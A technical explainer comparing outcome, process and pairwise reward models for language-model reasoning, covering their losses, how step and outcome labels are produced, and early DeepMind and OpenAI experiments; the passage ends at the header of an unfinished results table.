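# Outcome, process and pairwise reward models, and why they are hard to compare

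## What outcome, process and pairwise reward models predict

A reward model scores what a language model writes. It takes a prompt and an answer and usually returns one number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers make a reward model by further training a pretrained language model, called the backbone, on answers labeled for quality. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and developers may then train the policy on the scores.

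Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution. A pairwise reward model predicts which of two answers people, or other models acting as judges, will prefer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues named the first two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). The third uses a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The three names do not belong to a single classification, which causes much of the difficulty in comparing the models.

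### What the scores are for

One use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) writes the quantity that training pushes up as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r_P(x,y)\,],$$

the average score $r_P$ over prompts $x$ and the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to them. The subscript P stands for proxy. What developers want is a high ground-truth reward $r_G$, which they often cannot write down, and the whole procedure rests on the premise that raising the first raises the second.

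Outcome and step rewards come at different points in reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) assigns an outcome reward only at the last token (a token is a word or part of one) and zero to every earlier token. The policy therefore gets no information about which line of a long solution earned the reward. Step rewards come at the end of each step, and training maximises their sum.

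The other main use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N answers to the same prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) did this with 100 answers per problem on GSM8K, the paper's dataset of 8,500 grade-school math problems. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose up to about 400 answers per problem and then fell, presumably because a large enough set of answers includes some wrong ones that the reward model scores highly. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used up to 1,860 answers per problem and compared reward models by how often the answers they picked were correct.

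Best-of-N only needs a reward model to rank the answers to one prompt, but other uses need more. For example, Uesato and colleagues took 96 samples per problem, added up the estimated probabilities of correctness for samples with the same final answer, and chose the answer with the largest total. This method makes sense only if the scores are probabilities, and it cut the error rate by about one percentage point compared with plain best-of-N.

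During training, a program can often check the answer to an arithmetic problem without a learned reward model. But the program needs an answer key, and a user's new question comes without one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a learned model can also be applied where reference answers are costly or hard to verify, and that it can score the middle of a solution as well as its end.

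### Three losses

A loss is the quantity that training drives down, and it fixes what a model's output means. The commonest reward model in the training of chatbots uses the Bradley-Terry loss. The model gives each answer a score $r$, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

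The loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the answer the judge chose and $y_r$ is the one the judge rejected. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers the chosen answer is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the judge had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.70. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability and losses, so the scores have no natural zero.

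A preference reward model is trained on pairs of answers but scores one answer at a time. In the standard design described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small linear layer on top of the backbone converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single score.

A pairwise judge, by contrast, always takes two answers as input. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model an instruction, the prompt and two answers, and trains it to output the letter A or B, with a loss equal to minus the log-probability of the right letter. To score a single answer, *GRAM* has a language model write a reference answer, runs the comparison in both orders because judges tend to favour one position, and averages the two probabilities that the scored answer wins.

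The two designs are closer than they look. Wang and colleagues trained their judge with label smoothing, which moves a small share $\epsilon$ of the target probability from the right letter to the wrong one. If $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ are the judge's raw outputs for the two letters, the smoothed loss works out as

$$-\log\sigma(Z_a - Z_b) + \epsilon\,(Z_a - Z_b),$$

a Bradley-Terry loss plus a term that discourages overconfidence. What remains different is that $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ each depend on both answers. A preference reward model attaches one number to each answer and so can never put the first above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first. Nothing stops a pairwise judge from doing that.

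An outcome reward model learns from a label $z$ on one answer: 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong. Its output $p$ is a probability, and the usual loss is the cross-entropy

$$-\big[z\log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\big],$$

which is small when $p$ is close to the label and grows without limit as $p$ approaches the wrong end. In the per-answer version the model makes one prediction for the finished solution. In the per-token version it makes a prediction at every token, each with the same label as its target, and the loss averages over them. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM per token and then took the prediction at the final token as the score of the solution.

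The per-token model has to predict whether the final answer will be correct before the solution reaches it. Cobbe and colleagues found that this model learned more slowly than the per-answer model but ended up ahead, while the per-answer model soon began to overfit. They suggested that predicting throughout the solution encourages the model to evaluate the reasoning. But the per-answer model reached a similar level when they added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training. The per-token model's advantage may therefore come as much from regularisation as from evaluating the reasoning.

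A process reward model uses the same cross-entropy but applies it at the end of each step, with a separate label $z_i$ for step $i$ of $K$:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[z_i\log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

This loss can train either an ORM or a PRM, depending only on the labels. Uesato and colleagues used the same architecture for both of their reward models and trained each to predict "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. The ORM's label at each step recorded whether the whole solution ended in the right answer, while the PRM's recorded whether the steps so far were correct.

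The meaning of a step label varies between papers. Uesato and colleagues counted every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, even if it was sensible on its own. Lightman and colleagues asked labellers to judge each step in turn, allowed a third label, neutral, for ambiguous steps, and supervised their PRM only up to the first incorrect step. In both cases the PRM scores each step, but best-of-N ranks whole solutions by a single score, so researchers have to choose a rule for combining the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each factor is conditional on the steps before it. The common alternative is to take the minimum, and the choice of rule can change which answer is selected.

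### How a value function differs

People also confuse these three kinds of reward model with the value function from reinforcement learning, which can also score a text at each point along the way. *The Value Axis* (2026) defines a value function as the expected discounted future reward for a policy from a given state. For a partly written solution, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, and there is no discounting, the value of a state is the probability that this policy will finish correctly from there. This forecast depends on the policy, because a strong policy may recover from a confused partial solution that a weak one could not.

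Lambert separates ORMs from value functions by how they are trained and used. An ORM learns offline from fixed labels. A value function learns alongside the policy as the policy changes, and training uses it to work out how much better an answer turned out than expected. This is a fair description of practice, but the quantity predicted can be the same. Take all the training solutions that begin with a certain stretch of text, and let a share $q$ of them end in the right answer. The average cross-entropy at that point is $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = q$. A perfectly trained per-token ORM therefore predicts, in the middle of a solution, the chance that the policy which wrote the training samples will finish correctly. That is that policy's value function. Cobbe and colleagues in fact describe their per-token model as a "token-level value function". (They trained it with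 squared error rather than cross-entropy and found that switching made a negligible difference; squared error has its minimum at $p = q$ too.)

At the last token the answer is complete, so the ORM's score is an assessment of that answer rather than a forecast. Because best-of-N normally uses this final score, an ORM used this way is not acting as a value function, even if its scores at earlier tokens can be read as value estimates.

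With PRMs the confusion goes deeper, because the literature uses the name for two different predictions. A PRM trained on step correctness looks backwards: was this step right? *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the quality of a step as

$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_{\le t}),$$

where $s_{\le t}$ is the solution up to step $t$. That is a value function under another name. Liu and colleagues divide PRMs along just this line and note that a logically correct step need not raise the chance of a correct final answer. It may be true and useless. The reverse also happens, when a step is false but does no harm.

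Preference reward models have no such built-in interpretation for scores partway through an answer, because the Bradley-Terry loss is normally applied only to the score of the complete answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) nevertheless takes scores at earlier points and classifies each step by the change in score from the end of the previous step to the end of the current one, with the cut-off tuned on grade-school problems. A model that grades whole answers can therefore also be used to grade steps, which is another reason not to rely too much on the names.

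### Four separate questions

"Outcome" and "process" describe which piece of text a reward model evaluates, while "pairwise" describes either its training data or how it runs. A reward model can therefore be both a process model and a pairwise one.

Surveys have dealt with this by classifying reward models along several dimensions, but they choose different ones. Liu and colleagues use the unit being graded, the form of the output, and whether the model scores answers singly or in pairs. Pan and colleagues use architecture, granularity and the meaning of the reward. Four questions cover most of what matters when comparing models: what the model grades, what its labels record, how many answers it reads at once, and whether it returns a number or writes a verdict.

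| Model | Grades | Label records | Reads at once | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM trained on final-answer checks | answer | correctness | one answer | number |
| PRM trained on human step labels | step | correctness | one answer | number |
| Bradley-Terry model trained on people's choices | answer | preference | one answer | number |
| Bradley-Terry model trained on correct/incorrect pairs | answer | correctness | one answer | number |
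| Pairwise judge that writes a critique first | answer | preference | two answers | written verdict |
| PRM that writes out a check of each step | step | correctness | one answer | written verdict |

The table leaves out many combinations, some of which exist. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a process model that learns to grade steps from preference pairs, which are made by aligning incorrect solutions with a reference solution. A pairwise judge could likewise learn from labels that record only which of two solutions has the correct answer.

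The labels in the last column, discriminative and generative, are the least clear-cut. A discriminative reward model outputs a number directly, while a generative one writes an assessment before giving a verdict or a score. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues predicts a single token and uses that token's probability as the score. In their surveys, Pan and colleagues classify it as generative because it uses next-token prediction, and Liu and colleagues classify it as discriminative. Discriminative seems the better label because the model writes no assessment, but a reader who pools results from the two surveys could easily count it in both categories.

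### Two meanings of "outcome reward model"

The term ORM can mean a model that predicts the probability that an answer is correct or, more broadly, any model that scores whole answers. Zhong and colleagues use the narrow definition. Lambert's definition is the same in substance, and he notes that the term has been used in multiple ways. Liu and colleagues use the broad definition. They allow the score to represent correctness, human preference or task-specific quality, and they count cross-entropy, Bradley-Terry and squared-error training as ways to make an ORM. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) goes further by dividing all reward models into just two types, outcome-based and process-based, and describes their rewards as typically learned from human preferences.

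Under the broad definition, the preference model behind a chatbot is an ORM, so a finding that PRMs beat ORMs could mean either that step grading beats a correctness predictor or that it beats a model of what people like. The narrow definition keeps these two findings separate, so it is the better one to use.

The model in the fourth row of the table is hard to classify. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of solutions to problems with known answers. Each pair has a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, and the correct one is labelled "chosen". Lambert traces much of the confusion about ORMs to models like this, and says they are "technically not an ORM". He is right about the loss, because the model learns score differences within a problem and its output is not a probability of correctness. But it shares every entry in the table with the ORM in the first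 row, because its labels record correctness rather than preference. It is best described as a preference reward model trained on outcome labels. It can be used like an ORM in a best-of-N test, but its scores would have to be converted into probabilities for the weighted vote of Uesato and colleagues.

### One problem, three solutions

Sixty-four people, 16 of them children, split a £200 bill equally. What is the children's total share? The correct answer is £50. This example uses three solutions, each with three steps.

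- Solution A: the children's share is 16/64; dividing top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4; a quarter of £200 is £50.
- Solution B: the children's share is 16/64; striking out the digit 6 from top and bottom gives 1/4; a quarter of £200 is £50.
- Solution C: the children's share is 16/64; dividing top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4; a quarter of £200 is £40.

Solution B's second step makes no sense but happens to give the right fraction. Solution C uses the right method but makes a slip in its last line.

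Now suppose every reward model reproduces its own kind of label perfectly. The ORM gives A and B a 1 and C a 0, since only the final answer counts. The PRM marks the steps of A as 1, 1, 1 and those of C as 1, 1, 0. For B it gives 1, 0, 1 if each label depends only on that step, or 1, 0, 0 if a step counts as correct only when all the steps before it are correct too. Under the minimum rule, A scores 1 and both B and C score 0.

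A preference model depends on whose preferences it learns. A teacher may well prefer C to B, because C's author understands fractions and B's does not. Someone who only wants to settle the bill will prefer B. Suppose 70% of readers prefer C to B and 95% prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these shares into score gaps of $\ln(0.70/0.30) \approx 0.85$ and $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. The gaps add, so the model must also predict that about 98% of readers prefer A to B, even if the actual share is different.

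| What the error-free model reproduces | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | A = B, both above C |
| Whether each step is correct, minimum rule | A above B = C |
| The choices of these readers | A above C above B |

In a best-of-3 test, the PRM and the preference model would return A, while the ORM could return either A or B, which it scores equally. A and B both end in £50, so a test that checks only the final answer could not tell the three models apart. Without A, the ORM picks B, the preference model picks C, and the PRM has a tie. None of these results is a mistake, because each model has learned what its labels recorded. A test that scores models on the pair B and C would still fail at least one of them.

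Small changes in how a PRM or an ORM is defined can change how it ranks the three solutions. If the PRM estimates value instead of step correctness, solution B's bad step doesn't lower its score, because the text now contains the fraction 1/4 and a policy that continues from there will very likely write £50. Such a PRM gives B high scores throughout and C a zero at the end, so it ranks the three as the ORM does, provided the policy is equally likely to finish correctly however it reached the quarter. In one experiment, Lightman and colleagues labelled a solution's outcome "correct" only if a large PRM accepted every step. An error-free ORM trained on that label would rank A first and B and C equal, the same as the step-correctness PRM.

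Real models make errors, and these may not look like errors. Cobbe and colleagues show a solution much like B, with a correct final answer and faulty reasoning, that their verifier gave a low score. This was a false negative against the label the verifier was trained on, yet they comment that it scored the solution correctly.

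## How the training labels are made

Even a reward model that fits its labels perfectly reproduces their errors in its scores. A program can make outcome labels by checking answers against an answer key. Step labels require either someone's judgement or a great deal of sampling, and preference labels require someone to choose between answers.

### Outcome labels

The usual method is the one Cobbe and colleagues used for GSM8K in 2021, and Lightman and colleagues later trained their ORM in much the same way. It starts by fine-tuning a policy on the 7,500 training problems for two epochs (passes through the data). The policy then writes 100 solutions to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the key. This gives about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone having to read them. The policy needs enough training to learn the basic skills, but training it for longer than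 two epochs made its solutions less varied and reduced the number of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts.

One problem in the paper's appendix concerns a kennel with three German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kg of food a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3 kg. How much food do the dogs need in a week? The key says 147 kg. One sampled solution multiplies 5 by 7 and 2 by 7, adds the results and gets 49, so its label is 0. Another finds that the dogs eat 15 kg and 6 kg a day, multiplies the total by 7 and gets 147, so its label is 1. The 0 carries no information about where the first solution went wrong. (It feeds one Shepherd instead of three, and it multiplies the number of bulldogs by the number of days without asking how much a bulldog eats.)

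Outcome labels are easy to produce, but they contain errors. A solution with faulty reasoning gets a 1 if it reaches the right number. The answer key can also be wrong. Contractors solved every GSM8K problem a second time, and problems on which the two answers differed were repaired or dropped. In a further check of a smaller subset, contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems.

### Step marks by people

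The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues built from solutions to MATH, a dataset of harder problems than GSM8K. They first fine-tuned the policy, a version of GPT-4, to write one step per line so that labellers would not have to decide where each step ended.

One problem is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14. A sampled solution calls the numerator $x$, writes the denominator as $3x-7$, sets $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$, cross-multiplies to get $5x = 2(3x-7)$, and expands this to $5x = 6x-14$. All five lines are right. If the next line were $x = 7$, the labeller would mark it negative and stop there. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

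The instructions define a neutral step as one that is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, with computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. A true statement that rests on a long, unexplained calculation is therefore negative, so even these labels depend on more than whether a step is true. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several domains, uses similar criteria for its GOOD, OK and BAD steps and also marks a step BAD if checking it would take extensive effort.

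The two sets of criteria differ on steps that come after a mistake. In *VersaPRM*, a step that corrects an earlier error can be labelled GOOD, whereas most PRM800K solutions have no labels after the first negative step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives the usual reason for stopping there, which is that later steps inherit the error, so it is unclear what would make them correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) accordingly reduces the label to one number, the position of the first wrong step. A six-step solution then has seven possible labels, including "no error", compared with 64 if each step were marked right or wrong independently.

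In the phase that produced about 95% of the data, Lightman and colleagues ranked sampled solutions with their current best PRM and showed labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so the labels were likely to help improve it. The phase had ten rounds, and the team retrained the PRM between them. Because the team selected for wrong answers, only 13.2% of the solutions from this phase end in the right answer, although 74.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

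Before starting this phase, labellers had to mark 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time. The team collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control items and labels from tasks that labellers could not complete, the team had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

### Step marks by a language model

A language model can also label the steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from their own team at Alibaba, check every step in 860,000 solutions. *SCAN* (2025) describes this approach as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller PRM. The PRM presumably also learns to miss the errors that the large model misses.

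How well a model's marks agree with other judges' marks depends on the kind of step. In *PRO-Step* (2026), the model QwQ-32B marked the steps of a policy that searches for documents before it answers a question. The research team marked 50 of these solutions themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. A second audit compared QwQ-32B's marks with those of a frontier model, using the kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answer steps, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. The figure for reasoning steps is rough, because they made up only 10% of the audit and were judged on whether they added useful information, which is a vaguer test than whether a line of algebra is right. The low agreement is still a concern for process reward models in mathematics, which grade little except reasoning.

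### Step labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, made step labels without asking anyone to judge the step. They cut a solution off after step $i$, had a language model write $N$ continuations from there to a final answer, and checked those answers against the key. If $c_i$ of the continuations are correct, the step gets one of two labels:

$$z_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{c_i}{N}, \qquad z_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i \ge 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } c_i = 0. \end{cases}$$

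With $N = 8$, Math-Shepherd labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. It trained its PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, since a language model can learn the two labels as two special tokens.

A "step label" can therefore mark whether a step is valid or estimate how often a particular policy still succeeds after it. In the fraction problem, the line $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ is valid, but a policy that is weak at algebra might reach the right answer in only 2 of 8 continuations, which makes the soft label 0.25. If another solution contains the wrong line $5x = 6x-7$, and a stronger policy corrects the error in 6 of 8 continuations, the soft label is 0.75. A person would label the first line 1 and the second 0, while the hard label is 1 for both. Both soft labels are correct as estimates of success, but they score the wrong line higher than the valid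 one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a PRM on continuations turns it partly into a value function. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the difference between success and validity as label noise, because whether a step is correct should not depend on which policy continues it.

Wang, Li and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations per step. Accuracy fell as they added more continuations, which they attributed to false positives. The arithmetic supports this. If a policy recovers from a given wrong step with probability $q$ in each continuation, the hard label after $N$ continuations is 1 with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. For $q = 0.1$, that is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. More sampling therefore makes the hard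 label a less reliable sign that a step is valid, while the soft label converges to the policy's true success rate from that step.

Agreement is much lower on harder problems. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set and found accuracy between 61% and 67%, depending on which of seven Qwen models wrote the continuations. Using a larger model helped only a little. Among the general-purpose models, accuracy was 61.0% with 7 billion parameters and 63.1% with 32 billion. The 86% from *Math-Shepherd* is therefore not a safe guide to the accuracy of continuation labels in general.

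Xie and colleagues address this by having a language model read each successful continuation and count it as a failure if it reached the answer by explicitly correcting the step being labelled. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, this raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model's labels from 61.0% to 71.0%. Low scores on valid steps are harder to fix, because a later failure is not evidence that the earlier step was right or wrong.

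Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions with both a language-model judge and continuations, and kept the roughly 40% for which both methods located the error at the same step. Some of the disagreement must come from mistakes by the judge and from chance in the sampling. With eight continuations, a step with a true success rate of 0.5 gets a soft label of 0.25 or lower about one time in seven by chance alone.

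Continuations also take a lot of computing. Xie and colleagues' training set has about a million steps, so eight continuations per step comes to about eight million. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes an earlier method, OmegaPRM, that needs less computing because it uses binary search to find only the first wrong step. In a 16-step solution, this means testing about four positions instead of 16. But binary search is reliable only if continuations from the first error onward always fail, which isn't true when the policy repairs its errors.

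### Progress as a third target

A high success rate after a step may have little to do with the step, since the solution could already have been going well. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore label a step with the change in the success rate from before the step to after it:

$$A(s_h, a_h) = Q(s_h, a_h) - Q(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1}),$$

where $a_h$ is step $h$, $s_h$ is the problem and the text before that step, and $Q$ is the probability of a correct final answer once the step has been taken. In one of their examples, a search that keeps the partial solutions with the highest $Q$ retains a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raised it by 0.20, because the first began from a more promising position.

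The table gives the different labels for three steps. The counts are invented, and each step has its own policy.

| Step | Successes out of 8, before and after | Human mark | Hard label | Soft label | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid: $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ | 1, then 2 | positive | 1 | 0.25 | +0.125 |
| Wrong: $5x = 6x-7$ | 7, then 6 | negative | 1 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| Restates the question | 4, then 4 | neutral | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

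Progress agrees with the human marks here, but it can disagree with them. For example, striking out the digit 6 in the problem about splitting the bill is invalid, but it probably raises the chance of a correct answer. Progress is also harder to measure than success, because it is the difference between two noisy estimates. In the first row of the table, the standard error of the difference is about 0.19, which is larger than the difference itself. Setlur and colleagues found that it is better to sample more solutions when the sampling budget is small, and more continuations from each point when it is large.

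"Rewarding Progress" also argues that a second policy, the prover, should write the continuations. If the policy being trained writes them, adding rewards for progress in its own success rate leads to the same update as the outcome reward alone. The prover can't be too weak or too strong. If it fails from nearly every step, or succeeds from nearly every step, its success rate barely changes between steps and nearly every label is close to 0.

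One way to make a stronger prover is to let the policy draw $K$ solutions and keep a correct one if there is one, which raises the success rate from $q$ to $1-(1-q)^K$. Suppose a step raises the policy's success rate from 0.10 to 0.20. With $K = 4$, the prover's rate goes from 0.34 to 0.59, a gain of 0.25. With $K = 32$, it goes from 0.97 to almost 1, a gain of 0.03. The label on a step can therefore change several-fold with the choice of prover. In one set of search experiments with a small policy, $K = 4$ worked best.

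Setlur and colleagues reject the premise behind Xie and colleagues' complaint about noise. In their view, a process reward exists to help a policy reach correct final answers, and the policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. A reward model meant to find errors in a proof needs labels for validity, and a forecast of success will mislead anyone using it for that purpose. For a search judged only on its final answer, the forecast, or the change in it, is the more natural target. Unless a paper states which target it used, readers can't tell whether "step-level accuracy" refers to judging validity or predicting success.

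### Preference labels

Developers collect preferences because, as Lambert explains, nobody can write a clear loss function for what people want from a model's answers.

Suppose the prompt asks for a two-sentence note declining a colleague's wedding invitation. One answer is warm but vague about the reason, and the other gives a reason but sounds curt. An annotator picks the first. The training record consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It shows only that this annotator preferred the first note to the second. The chosen note may still be bad, and it could be the rejected answer in its next comparison. Annotators can also rank several answers at once, and a ranking of four answers gives six pairs.

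The annotators may be people or language models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an open dataset of human preferences across a range of tasks and languages. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces a much larger dataset, SynPref-40M, with 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. The curation uses human supervision for quality and language-model judges, guided by the human work, for scale. Because there are so many pairs, most of the labels probably record a model's prediction of what people prefer.

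### What annotation costs

Published accounts of labelling costs mostly give comparisons rather than prices. Lightman and colleagues say they did not run full-scale tests of their choices about which solutions to label because collecting the data was expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues say that continuations take a lot of computing but cost significantly less than human annotation, though they don't give a figure for the saving. Lambert names the cost and operational complexity of collecting preference data as a main challenge. These accounts are not enough to compare the three kinds of label per dollar.

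### Why the data do not interchange

A preference dataset can rarely be used to train all three kinds of reward model. The wedding note has no answer key, so a program can't give it an outcome label or check the results of continuations. Even when the prompt is a mathematics problem, the "chosen" answer may not be correct, since both answers may be wrong.

Outcome labels are easier to convert into pairs, because any correct solution can be paired with an incorrect solution to the same problem. But the conversion changes how much each problem contributes to the training data. If 50 of 100 solutions to a problem are correct, the problem yields 2,500 pairs. If all 100 are correct or all 100 are incorrect, it yields none, so the easiest and hardest problems drop out, even though an ORM could still train on their labels.

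In principle, step data already contain outcome labels, since every solution has a final answer. But the way researchers choose the solutions can make the data unsuitable for training an outcome reward model (ORM). Only 14.2% of PRM800K's solutions end correctly, and Lightman and colleagues judged that training an ORM on them alone would be problematic, so they trained theirs on a separate set.

Unlike outcome and preference data, step data also need a rule for dividing text into steps. Setlur and colleagues split solutions at line breaks, as PRM800K does, while Zhang and colleagues split them at blank lines. In *PRO-Step*, a step is an action, such as a search or an answer. The fraction solution that ends in $x = 7$ has six steps under the first rule, and the error is labeled in the sixth. If the policy had written the same six lines with no blank lines between them, the second rule would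 make them one step labeled 0, which gives no more information than an outcome label.

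## Early comparisons of outcome and process supervision in mathematics

Step labels take far more work to produce than outcome labels. Researchers at DeepMind in 2022 and at OpenAI in 2023 studied how much this extra work helps. The two teams measured different things, and in both main comparisons the outcome and process models differed in more than their labels. People often summarise the two papers as a tie followed by a clear win for process supervision, which leaves out these differences.

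### DeepMind's experiment on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues studied how best to supervise a whole system, including its policy. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that the system gets wrong. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains at least one wrong step. They estimated reasoning error by having people read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each system.

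One problem shows the reason for the second measure. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? One system worked out that he uses 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by 2 to get the correct answer, 12. A program that only checks final answers against an answer key would accept this solution despite the false statement in it.

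The policies started in one of two ways. Some saw only five worked examples in their prompt. The team fine-tuned the others on the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K, and counted this as process supervision because the policy learns to imitate every step. Several policies then went through expert iteration, a simple kind of reinforcement learning (RL) in which the policy writes many samples, a filter keeps the good ones, and the policy trains on what is left. Three filters were available:

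- Final-answer RL kept solutions with the right answer.
- ORM-RL drew 96 solutions to a problem and kept the one that the outcome model scored highest.
- PRM-RL drew 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one that the process model scored highest, and carried on from there.

At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem. The system then chose the final answer by majority vote or by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

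| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, final-answer RL | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples, final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Five examples, ORM-RL | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
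| Human solutions, ORM-RL | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, PRM-RL | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The paper's best-known finding, that outcome and process supervision give similar final-answer error, is based largely on the top two rows, neither of which uses a reward model. One policy learned from the answer key, which supplies one to four tokens per problem. The other learned from full solutions of hundreds of tokens, and its final-answer error was only 1.2 points lower. The gap in reasoning error was much larger, with 19.8% for the first policy and 11.4% for the second.

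The two reward models can be compared only in the results for a policy trained on human solutions without further RL. The PRM beat the ORM by 0.7 points on final answers, or about nine problems, and by 0.9 points on reasoning, or about two solutions in 200. The readers' judgements of the reasoning were too noisy to support a difference that small. Two people read each solution, and their agreement on whether the whole solution was sound had a kappa of only 0.34. Among solutions selected by the ORM, both readers found an error in 0.6%, and at least one reader did in 8.3%. After RL, the ORM did better than the PRM, and the lowest error rates on both measures came from a system whose reward model was trained only on outcome labels.

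The two reward models also did equally well as measures of confidence. When the system declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, final-answer error fell about fivefold with either model.

This near-tie is weak evidence about how the two kinds of supervision compare, because the PRM was fine-tuned from the ORM and would be expected to score similarly. The team had human step labels for only 1,560 solutions, too few to train a reward model from scratch. They therefore started from the finished ORM, which had trained on 96 solutions per problem (about 680,000 in all), and fine-tuned it on the step labels with a learning rate one-twentieth as large.

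### What the outcome model learned

More surprisingly, the ORM's predictions on 162 held-out solutions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels it was trained to predict (77%).

Timing explains part of this. If a five-step solution has a wrong fourth step and therefore a wrong answer, its outcome labels are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and its step labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The first three steps give the ORM no evidence of the later mistake, so it will reasonably predict success at each of them. If it then detects the mistake and predicts failure at the last two steps, its predictions match all five step labels but only two outcome labels.

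An appendix repeats the comparison for the last step only, where timing can't explain the result. The two labels differ there only when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the ORM still agreed more with the step labels. However, the set of 162 solutions probably included few of this kind. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

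The table has better evidence for their explanation. Among the policies that started from five examples, replacing final-answer RL with ORM-RL cut reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%, though neither system used step labels. The ORM is an imperfect predictor of correctness, so its advantage over training on correctness itself would make sense if it gives low scores to solutions that are right by luck.

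The ORM was still worse than the PRM at judging partial solutions. In preliminary trials, choosing the best of 96 candidates at each step, instead of choosing among finished solutions, raised final-answer error by about one percentage point with the PRM and about three with the ORM.

### OpenAI's headline result

Lightman and colleagues kept the policy fixed and compared only how well the reward models picked correct answers. The policy generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Each reward model selected one solution per problem, and a program graded it by its final answer.

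| Method of choosing | Problems solved | Out of 500 |
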